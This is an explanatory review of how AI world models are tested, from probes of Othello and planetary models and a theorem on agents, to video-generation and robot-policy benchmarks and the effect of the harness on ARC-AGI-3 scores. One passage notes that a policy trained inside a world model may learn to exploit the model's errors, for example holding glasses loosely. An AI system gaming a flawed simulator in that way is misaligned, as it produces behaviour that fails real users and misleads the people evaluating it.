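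Two versions of Othello-GPT show the same contrast. The one trained on computer-generated games did well on both measures and kept playing legally after forced detours. The one trained on championship games did badly on both and failed as soon as the detours began. The two had scored about equally on earlier tests. Models seem to learn more about the rules from varied data than from expert play, probably because experts reach so few of the possible positions.

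Language models were also tested on puzzles about the seating order of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the order. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, its compression score was only 21 per cent.

A model that passed these tests for every possible pair of routes would have recovered the world's rules exactly, at least in its outputs, but a tester can only sample pairs. A failure proves that the outputs do not fit a single map, but the model may still represent something it fails to use. In the taxi experiment, a probe could read the current junction more than 90 per cent of the time from models with very poor compression.

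### Training a model on a new task

Someone who understands gravity can apply it to questions they have never seen. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the same ability in a model by training it further on a few examples of a new task and studying how it generalises. The method is called an inductive bias probe, because a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another. Despite its name, the probe does not read the model's internal activity.

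Their main experiment concerns planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict orbits very accurately because he had found that they are ellipses, but he could not explain why. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

The gravitational force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The law can also be used to calculate things that the elliptical orbits alone don't show, such as how hard the sun pulls on a planet.

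Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its mean squared error on the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

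They repeated the test with thousands of simulated solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted the predicted forces. The program found a different formula in each of five samples. One of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not depend on distance. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times, so the examples contained enough information.

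The general version of the test uses many artificial tasks instead of one. The researchers created 100 small datasets in which the right answer depends only on the state of the world, trained a separate copy of the model on each, and compared the copies' answers on new inputs. A model that generalises from the state should give similar answers for similar states. The planet model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

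The results for Othello are mixed. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to output the board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged, so it seems to have learned just enough of the board to play. On their measure of telling boards apart, where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.62, and one with no earlier training scored 0.84. But on a new task, saying which colour has more discs, earlier training on Othello raised accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent. The transformer had therefore learned something useful about the board from the Othello games, so a low score on this measure does not prove that a model has learned nothing about it.

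The planet result may also depend on how the researchers presented the data. They divided each axis of the map into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. At the start of training, the model could not tell that interval 3,500 was next to interval 3,501. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the model never learned a good enough map of space to calculate distances, let alone forces. In their own training, they used ordinary coordinates instead of tokens and added noise to the past positions so that their model would learn to handle its own errors.

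They also varied how many past positions the model could see. By Newton's law, two are enough if the time step Δt is short:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM · r(t) / |r(t)|³ · Δt²

Here r is the planet's position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass, and the last term is the sun's pull. A model that sees only two positions has to calculate something like this term. Linear probes recovered the force from such a model with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. In a model that saw 100 positions, they recovered the shape of the ellipse just as precisely, but the force less so, with an R² of about 0.9.

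The model with the ellipses predicted better, because a curve through 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. Anyone choosing between these models by prediction error would therefore pick Kepler's approach over Newton's. The ellipses are enough to forecast an orbit but do not give the force, so whether they count as a world model depends on what the model is for. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian model to do better in unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation and did not repeat the test with new tasks.

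Success on an inductive bias probe is good evidence that a model will apply what it has learned about a world to new problems. Failure means that it does not do so by default, given that form of data and amount of extra training. Outsiders can rarely train a company's model further, so Vafa and colleagues tried a smaller test on three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They put the positions and ten force values from each of five solar systems into the prompt and asked for the remaining values, without saying that these were forces. Most of the answers were poor, but a model could know Newton's law and still fail to recognise that the unlabelled numbers were forces.

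### A theorem about capable agents

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently without an internal one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent with sufficiently general abilities must have an internal model.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) never change, there are at least two actions, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent acts without randomness. Its failure rate δ limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent on every goal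 up to length n. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time.

If n is greater than 1, anyone who can query such an agent's choices can estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives a procedure for doing this. Suppose a robot pushes a plastic cup near the edge of a table, and the cup falls 70 per cent of the time. The tester wants to learn this figure from the robot. The robot will push the cup ten times, putting it back after each push, but must first commit to one of two goals: the cup falls at most r times, or it falls more than r times. When r is 6, the best choice is "more than 6", which has a 65 per cent chance. When r is 7, the best choice is "at most 7", which has a 62 per cent chance. From this switch, the tester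 can infer that the median number of falls is 7, and so that the probability is between roughly 0.64 and 0.73, without watching any pushes. A less capable robot may switch a little too early or too late, which is why the bound depends on δ.

For the cup, with δ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 if n is 11 and 0.07 if n is 101. The bound is much weaker for rare events. If something happens only 1 per cent of the time, the error at n = 101 can be 1.5 percentage points, so the agent may not have learned that it can happen at all, which is a serious gap if the event is an accident. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover the probabilities from agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, so such agents need no world model.

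A simplified procedure was tested on agents in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. These agents broke the assumptions, because each failed completely at some goals. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. It may therefore work even when an agent doesn't meet the strict condition, at least in a world this small.

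Real environments break most of the other assumptions too. A broken glass never returns to its place on the table, so a robot cannot get from every state to every other. It sees only part of a house at a time, and the owner may move the furniture. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the result still holds under partial observation and randomness. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses agents that are better at some tasks than others. It replaces the single guarantee with a separate one for each transition, based on how well the agent achieves goals built around that transition. A robot that handled cups reliably but not doors could then have a certified model of cups alone.

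Because the procedure uses only an agent's choices, it could in principle work on a private model. Accurate estimates would prove that the agent's behaviour contains the information needed to simulate its environment but, as Richens and colleagues point out, not that the agent uses this information to plan. Inaccurate estimates might mean that the agent understands its environment poorly, or that it understands it well but plans badly.

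### Asking for predictions

The simplest method is to ask a model what will happen next. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 100,000 questions to test models that take both images and text. One question shows a car and asks which picture shows where it will be after turning left. The wrong pictures come from simulations with a different action or starting point, so they look as realistic as the right one.

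Gao and colleagues test perception as well as prediction. Of the 11 models they tried from the GPT-4o generation, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best average score on perception, 68.8 per cent. The models were good at naming colours but poor at judging motion. GPT-4o gave the correct path of a moving object 30 per cent of the time in one simulator and 29 per cent in another, where guessing would give 25 per cent and people scored 76 and 100 per cent respectively. The human answers were majority votes among three people, so they were probably more accurate than a typical person's. Several models tended to judge blue objects as faster than green ones.

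Accuracy was close to chance on predictions that involved a chain of actions or a combination of causes. But a model that cannot detect how a ball is moving will also fail to predict where it goes, even if it has learned how collisions work. Wrong predictions are strong evidence against a world model only when the model has described the present correctly.

Text-based tests don't depend on how well a system processes images. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* describes an experiment in which researchers at the Southern University of Science and Technology, Microsoft Research, Princeton and other institutions asked language models to simulate text-based environments by predicting what each would return after an action. One environment is a household in which an agent might cool a cup and put it in a coffee machine. After seeing three examples,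 Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next state there correctly 77 per cent of the time. This accuracy is less useful over many steps, because if errors were independent, the model would get ten steps in a row right only about 7 per cent of the time.

The researchers then trained two much smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on records of agents acting in the environments. Accuracy rose to over 99 per cent in the household and about 98.6 per cent in a simulated science laboratory, but only to about 70 per cent in a set of narrative puzzles. In the household and the laboratory, accuracy stopped improving after about 20,000 records, while in a simulated online shop it kept improving up to 70,000.

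Agents also planned inside the simulator and carried out the plans in the real environment. In the more structured environments, these plans succeeded at least 90 per cent as often as plans the agents made by acting directly in the real environment. For example, if direct planning succeeded in 60 of 100 tasks, plans from the simulator would succeed in at least 54. In the shop, the ratio averaged about 70 per cent, but it rose to nearly 100 when the simulation began with real observations. The simulator had apparently learned how the shop responds to clicks but not everything in stock.

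Successful plans are better evidence than accurate single answers, because a plan fails if the simulator is wrong at any important step. However, the results after training are evidence about what a language model can learn from thousands of examples, so only the 77 per cent is evidence about whether it already had a world model.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, is the newest model in any of these experiments. GPT-6 Astra has since written down explicit rules for unfamiliar games while playing ARC-AGI-3, so the low scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o are a poor guide to current systems.

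### Can rules of thumb pass?

Vafa and colleagues cite researchers who looked inside an Othello model and found what they call a "bag of heuristics" instead of a coherent world model. One such heuristic might be that an empty square is a legal move if the disc next to it is the opponent's and the one beyond that is the player's own. Enough of these rules together cover most positions.

A patchwork of rules like this can pass a probing test, and even a test that edits the model's activity. The rule about neighbouring discs depends on what is on each square, so changing how the model's activity represents a square changes the legal moves that the rule produces. The findings about Othello-GPT are therefore compatible, since the model may keep an accurate board but use many separate rules to update it and choose moves.

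The compression test is harder to pass with a patchwork of rules, because two routes to the same junction may trigger different rules. In a town with three junctions, a model could have a rule for every short route. Manhattan has far too many routes for that, and the taxi models failed the test there. A test that trains the model further on a new task is harder still to pass, since rules that predict positions may not help predict forces. But failing that test does not prove that a model is a patchwork. A model that had learned only Kepler's ellipses, which are a single coherent theory, could also fail to predict forces.

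The theorem makes the distinction between a collection of rules and a world model less important. If a collection of rules lets an agent achieve every long goal nearly as often as the best possible agent, a tester can extract accurate transition probabilities from the rules, and they contain a world model in the sense Richens and colleagues define. A defender of Brooks could accept this and say that the information exists only as a pattern in the agent's habits. In practice, real collections of rules have gaps, which make the agent fail at some of the goals.

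Direct questions are the easiest test to pass with rules of thumb, provided the questions resemble the training data. The household simulator reached 99 per cent after thousands of examples, in an environment with fixed rules. A tester could make the questions harder by telling the model that the fridge now heats its contents. A model that has only learned that cups come out of fridges cold will probably still predict a cold cup.

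## How are systems that generate or simulate worlds tested?

Simulator-type world models are easier to examine than language models because testers can see their predictions directly. If a model generates a video of a hand pushing a glass near the edge of a table, a tester can score the video, check whether it changes correctly when the push changes, or let a robot act on the prediction and record how often the glass breaks. A system that does well on one of these tests may do badly on another.

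### Scoring the video

Older benchmarks for video generators mostly measure picture quality. Some of their programs rate each frame for sharpness and visual appeal. Others check that objects look the same from one frame to the next and move smoothly. None of them check whether objects obey gravity, so a video of a robot arm hanging unsupported in mid-air can still score well if the arm is sharp, well lit and identical in every frame.

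Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *WorldModelBench*, use a floating robot arm to argue for scoring physics separately. They assembled 350 prompts, each with a text instruction and a starting image, from seven areas that include driving, robotics and human activities. People then gave each video up to 10 points:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Following the instruction | 0 if the subject is missing or stays still, 1 for the wrong action, 2 for an incomplete one, 3 for a complete one |
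| Physics | 1 each if nothing moves without a force, solids keep their shape and size, liquids flow naturally, objects do not pass through one another, and nothing defies gravity |
| Basic quality | 1 for clean frames, 1 for no flicker or sudden jumps |

Sixty-five people cast 8,336 votes on 14 models. Each vote consists of eight labels, which makes about 67,000 labels in total. Kuaishou's Kling 1.5 had the highest average score, 8.82, but it completed the instruction in only 61 per cent of its videos. Objects deformed in 12 per cent of them and passed through one another in 11 per cent.

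Models that produced cleaner frames did not necessarily simulate physics better. The commercial model Luma produced clean frames in 81 per cent of its videos and the open model Mochi in 63 per cent, but Mochi completed more instructions, and the two scored almost the same on physics. Li and colleagues also compared their results with those of VBench, an established suite for general video quality. The models' win rates against one another on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.69 for frame quality but only 0.28 for physics.

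The 10-point total also has a weakness, because a model can earn 7 points without predicting anything. A clip in which nothing moves breaks no law of physics, so it earns those points if it is clean and nothing in the first frame ought to be moving. Six of the nine open models averaged less than 7. The score for following the instruction is therefore more informative than the total.

Because human votes are slow and expensive, Li and colleagues trained a small AI judge to predict them. Its totals were on average 4.1 per cent higher than the human ones, and its ranking of the 14 models differed from the human ranking only where two models were nearly tied. But this comparison covers all 350 prompts, so it apparently includes videos from the judge's training data. When the judge scored single criteria in videos it had not seen, it was wrong in roughly 16 to 32 per cent of cases, depending on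 the criterion and the prompting method. Many of these errors cancel out over hundreds of videos, so the judge is more useful for ranking models than for deciding whether a particular video obeys the laws of physics.

### The end state and the process

A video can also end correctly after something impossible has happened. *V-ReasonBench* (2025) scores only the last frame and uses tasks whose answer appears in that frame, which makes scoring quick and unambiguous. But if the task were to show an apple falling from a branch, a video in which the apple vanished and reappeared on the ground would pass.

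*WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also checks the process. Each of its 436 cases has a starting image, an instruction, and five to seven questions with known answers. For the apple, a question about the state might be whether it ends up on the ground, and one about detail might be whether it is still whole. Others would cover the order of events and the mechanism, such as whether the apple speeds up as it falls. One AI model answers the questions from the video, and another marks the answers.

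The score is

score = A^0.8 · D^0.2

where A is the share of all questions with the right answer, and D is the average of the accuracies on order and on mechanism. Suppose two generators both have A = 0.40. If D is also 0.40 for one of them, its score is 40 per cent. If D is 0.20 for the other, because its videos show the right objects but the wrong changes, its score is about 35 per cent. The penalty is mild, since the questions about change already count towards A.

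ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 scored highest of the 11 generators, at 39.8 per cent. The five commercial systems scored between 32 and 40 per cent and the six open ones between 14 and 18. For the open systems that Wu and colleagues analysed further, D was only 54 to 63 per cent of A, compared with 71 to 91 per cent for the commercial ones, so the open systems were particularly weak at showing how a scene changes.

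Wu and colleagues also repeated the test with prompts that described the change in more detail. Accuracy rose by 10 to 15 percentage points for the open models and from 35.1 to 45.4 per cent for OpenAI's Sora 2, the only commercial system they tried both ways. Some failures may therefore come from failing to predict what should happen rather than from being unable to draw it, but the researchers acknowledge that longer prompts can help for other reasons.

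To check the score, 15 trained annotators rated videos from these generators. The ranking by score had a correlation of 0.955 with the ranking by people. A simpler method, in which an AI judge compares two videos directly, reached only 0.804. That judge received eight frames from every video regardless of length, so the longer clips from Sora 2 seemed to contain more events. It ranked two versions of Sora 2 first and second, whereas people ranked them fifth and sixth. Visual appeal makes up 30 per cent of the human ratings, so they do not measure reasoning alone.

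### Objects out of view

If someone puts a key in a drawer and closes it, the key should still be there when the drawer opens. *Do Video Generators Track the World Across Segments?* (2026) introduces StateBench, which has 200 cases of this kind. A first clip establishes a fact, such as what a person is holding, and ends on a frame that does not show it. The system then has to continue the video with an action that reveals the fact, and the prompt must not give away the answer. In 85 cases the fact was visible earlier, in 65 something hid the process that produced it, and 50 involve more complicated changes.

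An AI model from Alibaba's Qwen family checks the continuations against a list. The same model is also part of the paper's proposed method for tracking hidden states, so it might favour videos made with that method. An independent judge would make the comparison more convincing.

WBench, from Fudan University and a team at the Chinese company Meituan, also covers memory. According to OhmyNews' *월드모델이 가상과 현실의 장벽을 허물다*, an article friendly to the developers it covers, a system called HiDream-O1-World scored 88.0 for consistency and 73.3 for physical plausibility. The consistency score concerns whether a scene and its layout stay stable as the video continues. Keeping a scene stable is easier than keeping track of a hidden change. If somebody moves the key while the camera points elsewhere, a system that restores the room exactly as it was would look consistent but put the key in the wrong place.

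### Response to actions

*World Reasoning Arena* (PAN Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) has a system simulate different actions from the same starting scene, including instructions with several steps, because a good video of one push does not show whether the system can predict the effect of a different one. It also tests whether long simulations stay accurate and coherent, and whether an agent can use them to compare possible futures and choose one.

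*PAN* (2025) presents these abilities as a hierarchy. A simulation cannot stay accurate over many steps if single steps are wrong, and an agent cannot plan reliably with a simulation that drifts. This order helps locate faults, though a plan may still work if the errors do not affect the choice of action. The same team developed the PAN world model and the benchmark used to evaluate it, so independent test results would be stronger evidence.

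Comparing responses is difficult because systems accept different commands. One might take key presses and another a sentence. *iWorld-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for interactive world models with 2,100 selected videos, describes them all in one form:

V(t+1) = W(I(t), C(t))

The world model receives the current frame and a control signal with four components, and returns the next stretch of video. A common format lets a tester give every system an equivalent command.

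*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores a system's response with two measures that give very different results. For "action following", it gives the system three different instructions for the same first frame and calculates how much the videos differ. For "trajectory accuracy", it compares the path of a robot's arm with a recording of the correct movement. CtrlWorld, a model built for robotics, came first of 14 on trajectory accuracy but eleventh on action following. The text-controlled version of Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict 2.5 came first on action following but second to last on trajectory accuracy.

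The measure of difference does not check whether the response is correct. A system that swaps left and right when told to push the glass still produces two different videos. Comparing the video with a recording gives better evidence, but a recording shows only the action somebody took. To check other actions, a tester needs a simulator or a robot that can restart from the same position. When chance affects the outcome, as when a glass shatters, even a perfect model will rarely reproduce the one that was recorded.

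### Long rollouts

Small errors accumulate over a rollout. Suppose that every step adds an error of e and multiplies the existing error by g. After n steps, the total is

E(n) = e · (1 + g + g² + … + g^(n−1))

If each step adds 1 millimetre of error to the predicted position of a glass, and earlier errors carry over unchanged (g = 1), the error after 50 steps is 5 centimetres. If earlier errors grow by 5% at each step (g = 1.05), because a misplaced glass makes the next prediction slightly worse, the error is about 21 centimetres. A test that supplies the real frame before each prediction would show an error of 1 millimetre in both cases.

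Testers therefore need to let the model continue from its own output. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, feed recorded actions into a world model and measure how closely the resulting video matches the real one. A tester can plot this match against the number of steps to see how long the model remains usable. A single average would not distinguish a small constant error from one that grows until the video is unusable.

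### Using predictions to control a robot

Shang and colleagues also test what a robot can do with a world model's predictions. In one experiment, the model generates 25 examples of a task. The researchers use these to train a policy, a program that chooses a robot's actions from its camera images, and count how often the policy succeeds. In another, the world model plans the task by generating a video of it. A second program converts the video into movements, which a robot carries out in a simulator.

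They ran both experiments with six world models and two tasks, adjusting a bottle and pressing a bell. The table compares one of their visual measures with the average success rate on the two tasks:

| World model | Image quality (0 to 1) | Policy trained on its videos | Its own plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoW | 0.46 | 58% | 20.5% |
| Vidar | 0.41 | 33% | 10.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.39 | 28% | 16% |
| RoboMaster | 0.35 | 37.5% | 14% |
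| TesserAct | 0.33 | 18% | 18% |
| Genie Envisioner | 0.23 | 14% | 15% |

WoW was best on all three measures, so a model can have both visual and functional quality. But Vidar had the second-best images and the worst plans, while Genie Envisioner had by far the worst images and made better plans than two of the others. A policy trained on real data succeeded 71.5 per cent of the time, well ahead of every world model here.

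The researchers also combine 16 measures of video quality into one score. Its correlation was 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with success at training policies, and only 0.360 with success at planning. The last two figures are uncertain because they come from six models. If each model counts as one data point, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.360 runs from about −0.64 to 0.91, so the experiment is too small to rule out a strong relationship between video quality and success at planning.

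*RoboWM-Bench* (2026) uses world models to generate videos of a human hand or a robot arm doing tasks such as putting an object on a plate. Software converts the movements into commands for a simulated robot, which cannot correct itself as it follows them. Each task has ten starting arrangements. The videos got nearly perfect scores on PAI-Bench, which measures how plausible they look. On the eight robot tasks, however, the best general-purpose model, Alibaba's Wan 2.6, succeeded only 22.5 per cent of the time on average, and Google's Veo 3.1 succeeded 10 per cent of the time.

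Some of the reasons are visible in the videos. In one, an object rises when the fingers only touch it. A viewer may not notice, but a robot that copies the movement lifts nothing. In others, the robot's arm changes shape slightly, so its hand seems to reach a place the real arm would miss. Hands did better than robot arms, probably because the training videos contain far more of them. When the researchers trained Cosmos-Predict 2.5 further on 50 recordings per task, its average on the robot tasks rose from 5 to 49 per cent, so much of its initial weakness came from unfamiliarity with the robot.

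### Ranking policies inside a world model

Testing policies on real robots is slow, and mistakes can be expensive. A developer with several candidate policies would like to test them in a world model first and try only the best on a real robot. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that, for this purpose, the model's results should match real results on how policies rank, how often they succeed and what risks they carry.

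Suppose a robot has 30 seconds to lift a glass onto a shelf. Policy A grips firmly but moves slowly, policy C grips loosely but moves fast, and policy B is in between. In 100 real attempts each, A runs out of time 20 times and drops the glass 10 times, B runs out of time 15 times and drops it 35 times, and C runs out of time 10 times and drops it 60 times. One world model generates beautiful video in which the glass never slips, while another generates blurry video in which it slips too often.

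| Policy | Real successes | In the beautiful model | In the blurry model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, slow and firm | 70 | 80 | 25 |
| B, in between | 50 | 85 | 15 |
| C, fast and loose | 30 | 90 | 5 |

The beautiful model counts only the failures from running out of time, so it ranks the three policies in reverse order. A developer relying on it would choose C, which drops 60 glasses in 100. The blurry model ranks all three correctly. Both models' success counts are off by 35 on average, so the developer could not have told which model to use from sharpness or average error.

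Researchers usually report two measures of agreement. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of results follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is −1 for the beautiful model and 1 for the blurry one. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) also reflects how much the wrongly ranked policies differ in real success. For each policy, the tester finds all the policies that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it and takes the largest real difference in success. MMRV is the average of these differences. For the beautiful model they are 40, 20 and 40, so its MMRV is about 33. For the blurry model they are all zero.

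Several studies have found good agreement between simulated and real results. *WorldEval* (2025) compares four policies on real robots and in generated videos, and reports a high Pearson's r and a low MMRV. DexVLA and π0 did well in both settings, while OpenVLA did worse in both. This is encouraging, but four policies is a small sample, and it is easier to identify a clearly weak policy than to separate close competitors. Quevedo and colleagues also found that their world model preserved the ranking of policies, even though it had trouble simulating contact with objects realistically.

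*RoboScape* (2025) reports a correlation of r = 0.953 with a conventional simulator rather than a real robot. The policies were versions of a single program saved at different points in its training. Early and late versions can differ greatly in how often they succeed, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve than with policies that are about equally good.

World models also tend to make tasks look too easy. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found this in both models it compared, using three policies and three tasks. Shang and colleagues found that two models gave higher success rates than the simulator, and suspect that the models had learned too much from successful examples. OhmyNews describes a similar fault in video generators, which may show a robot catching a cup it would really have dropped. Overestimating success need not affect how policies rank. But if a policy succeeds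 95 times in 100 in the model and 70 times in reality, its operator will expect 5 failures and get 30.

Most of these studies cover only a handful of policies. *GigaWorld-1* introduces a much larger benchmark, WMBench, which compares seven video world models using more than 324,000 simulated rollouts matched with real robot runs. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) adds touch, real robots, and policies that learn by trial and error inside the world model. Training a policy this way demands more of the model than ranking finished policies does, because the policy may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In the beautiful model, a policy would learn to hold glasses loosely, since a loose grip saves time and never drops one.

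### The argument for judging by decisions

The main argument for testing world models through decisions is that such tests give weight to the errors that change what happens, without anyone having to list them beforehand. In the glass example, a wrong reflection makes no difference to the robot, but an error of a few millimetres at the fingertips can decide whether it lifts the glass or drops it. Picture measures may treat the reflection as the larger error because it covers more pixels.

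The final result of these tests does not identify the cause of a failure, and the same objection applies to ARC-AGI-3. When a plan fails in WorldArena, the world model may have predicted badly, or the program that converts video into movements may have converted a good prediction incorrectly. In a policy test, the judge that decides whether the robot succeeded could also be wrong.

Testers can partly solve this by checking each component separately. RoboWM-Bench ran its conversion software on videos of successful real movements, and the simulated robot succeeded in 97.1 per cent of cases for human hands and 95.7 per cent for robot arms. It also replayed 140 real robot runs in the simulator, half of them failures, and got the same outcome every time. The conversion and the simulator therefore cause few failures with real videos. The conversion could still cause more with generated videos,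 because software that learned from real arms may misread an arm that has changed shape.

The researchers also record how far each attempt gets. With videos of a human hand putting an object in a drawer and closing it, two models fail in different places:

| Stage reached | Wan 2.6 | LVP |
|---|---|---|
| Touches the object | 100% | 100% |
| Lifts it | 80% | 70% |
| Holds it above the drawer | 80% | 60% |
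| Places it inside | 80% | 50% |
| Closes the drawer | 80% | 40% |

All of Wan 2.6's failures occur at the grip, whereas LVP, a model specialised in interaction, also loses one more attempt at each later stage. Wan 2.6 needs to predict contact better, and LVP also needs to stay accurate for longer. The final success rates of 80 and 40 per cent would not have shown this difference. These percentages are rough because each model had only ten attempts.

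Decision tests are also narrow. A model that ranks policies correctly for lifting glasses may fail with towels, where it has to predict how cloth folds. Tests of individual abilities can help explain such failures and suggest where else the model might fail, so they remain useful even if models are ultimately judged by the decisions they support.

### The REAL evaluation system

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) tries to cover this whole range with REAL, which it released on 24 November 2026. REAL is an evaluation system for "physical AI", meaning AI that understands and acts in the physical world. 智东西's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, describes 158 indicators that cover models, complete robots and practical applications. 北京商报's *物理AI有了新考场* (2026) lists the five areas they belong to: basic intelligence, learning and adaptation, coexistence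 with people, safety and reliability, and practical use.

The ranking of world models uses only 31 of the indicators. BAAI tested 16 models on 1,113 items, and Kling 4.0 came first with 53.32 points. Commercial models averaged 48.7 points and open ones 30.3. BAAI found weaknesses in how the models understand space, physical laws and causes, and in how they predict posture and forces under constraints.

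In June, BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, had complained that many evaluations focus on video generation, which he did not consider the core ability of a world model. But REAL's first ranking of world models also covers mainly video generators. Under the OpenWorldLib definition reported by The Decoder, generators that only turn text into video would not count as world models. Wang thinks people should worry less about the definition and more about whether a system works reliably and cheaply in the physical world.

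Three other rankings bring REAL closer to that aim. One ranks 30 models on reasoning about physical situations, using 13,262 questions from 27 public benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 75 points. The models averaged 83.8 on scientific understanding and 37.8 on short-term memory. The other two rankings each compare ten policies for handling objects. π0.5 led the simulation ranking, which has 98 tasks, and InternVLA-A1.5 led the real-robot ranking, which has 50. Because the tasks differed, the different winners do not prove that the simulation ranks policies wrongly. BAAI could check this by comparing the same policies on matching tasks in both settings.

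BAAI also develops its own models and announced two at the same event. One of them, Innata-0, includes a component that predicts future states, and BAAI reports a score of 67.63 for it on WorldArena 2.0, the highest among open models. Because BAAI both builds and ranks models, outsiders need to be able to check its results.

### Do the rankings agree?

The benchmarks overlap most in checking whether a video looks physically plausible, and less in testing control or decisions. Four models appear in WorldReasonBench, WorldArena and RoboWM-Bench, which allows a rough comparison. The success rates here are averages over the eight robot tasks and over seven tasks with human hands, from pushing a button to folding a towel.

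| Model | WorldReasonBench score | Image quality in WorldArena | Success with human-hand videos | Success with robot videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 35.3 | 0.66 | 41% | 10% |
| Wan 2.6 | 32.4 | 0.68 | 76% | 22.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 17.5 | 0.39 | 36% | 5% |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 16.9 | 0.67 | 12% | 5% |

The question-based score and both success rates rank the two commercial models, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, above the two open ones. They differ on which commercial model is better, but the gap in WorldReasonBench is too small to be reliable. The open model Cosmos-Predict 2.5 nearly matches the best model on image quality but comes last or joint last on every other measure. The comparison is imperfect because WorldReasonBench used a faster version of Veo and WorldArena trained the open models further on robot data.

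WorldModelBench and REAL also found commercial models ahead on average, so this is the most consistent result across the benchmarks. Driving models show a similar split between looks and behaviour. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and Yan, 2026) reports that those with convincing textures often violate physics, while those with stable geometry behave less realistically, and that no model is best at everything.

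Raw scores from these tests are not comparable. Kling scored 8.82 out of 10 on WorldModelBench, 32.7 out of 100 on WorldReasonBench and 53.32 on REAL. The results are for different versions of Kling, and the tests differ in difficulty. Avoiding five kinds of physical error is easier than answering detailed questions about what should happen next.

Agreement between benchmarks is also weaker evidence when they use similar judges. WorldReasonBench, StateBench and parts of WorldArena all rely on Qwen models. If those models overlook a kind of error, all three benchmarks may miss it. Wu and colleagues checked for this by having judges from OpenAI and Google repeat their video comparisons, and these also ranked the commercial generators above the open ones. However, the judges differed in how often they agreed with the human raters on which of two videos was better, from 63 to 74 per cent of the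 time, even with ties left out. The choice of judge could therefore decide the ranking of close competitors.

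## When does a benchmark score mislead?

The choice of harness can change a score far more than the choice of judge. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day in September 2026.

### What the harness lets a model remember

Where the Standard harness keeps only the model's own notes, the Provider Adapter harness preserves its private reasoning from one request to the next. It also condenses the record of a long game to make room for more, a process called compaction. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

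| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The two published scores come from different rows. At high effort, the harness accounts for 45 points, more than the 37-point gap between the headline figures. With the adapter, effort hardly affects the score. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none.

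OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol's context kept its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 frames fit. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on those games.

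ARC Prize keeps its official harness (the software around a model) plain so that differences in scores reflect the models and not the engineers' work. Gains from a more elaborate harness may not carry over to new tasks. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one game with a hand-made harness but 0 on an unfamiliar game with the same harness.

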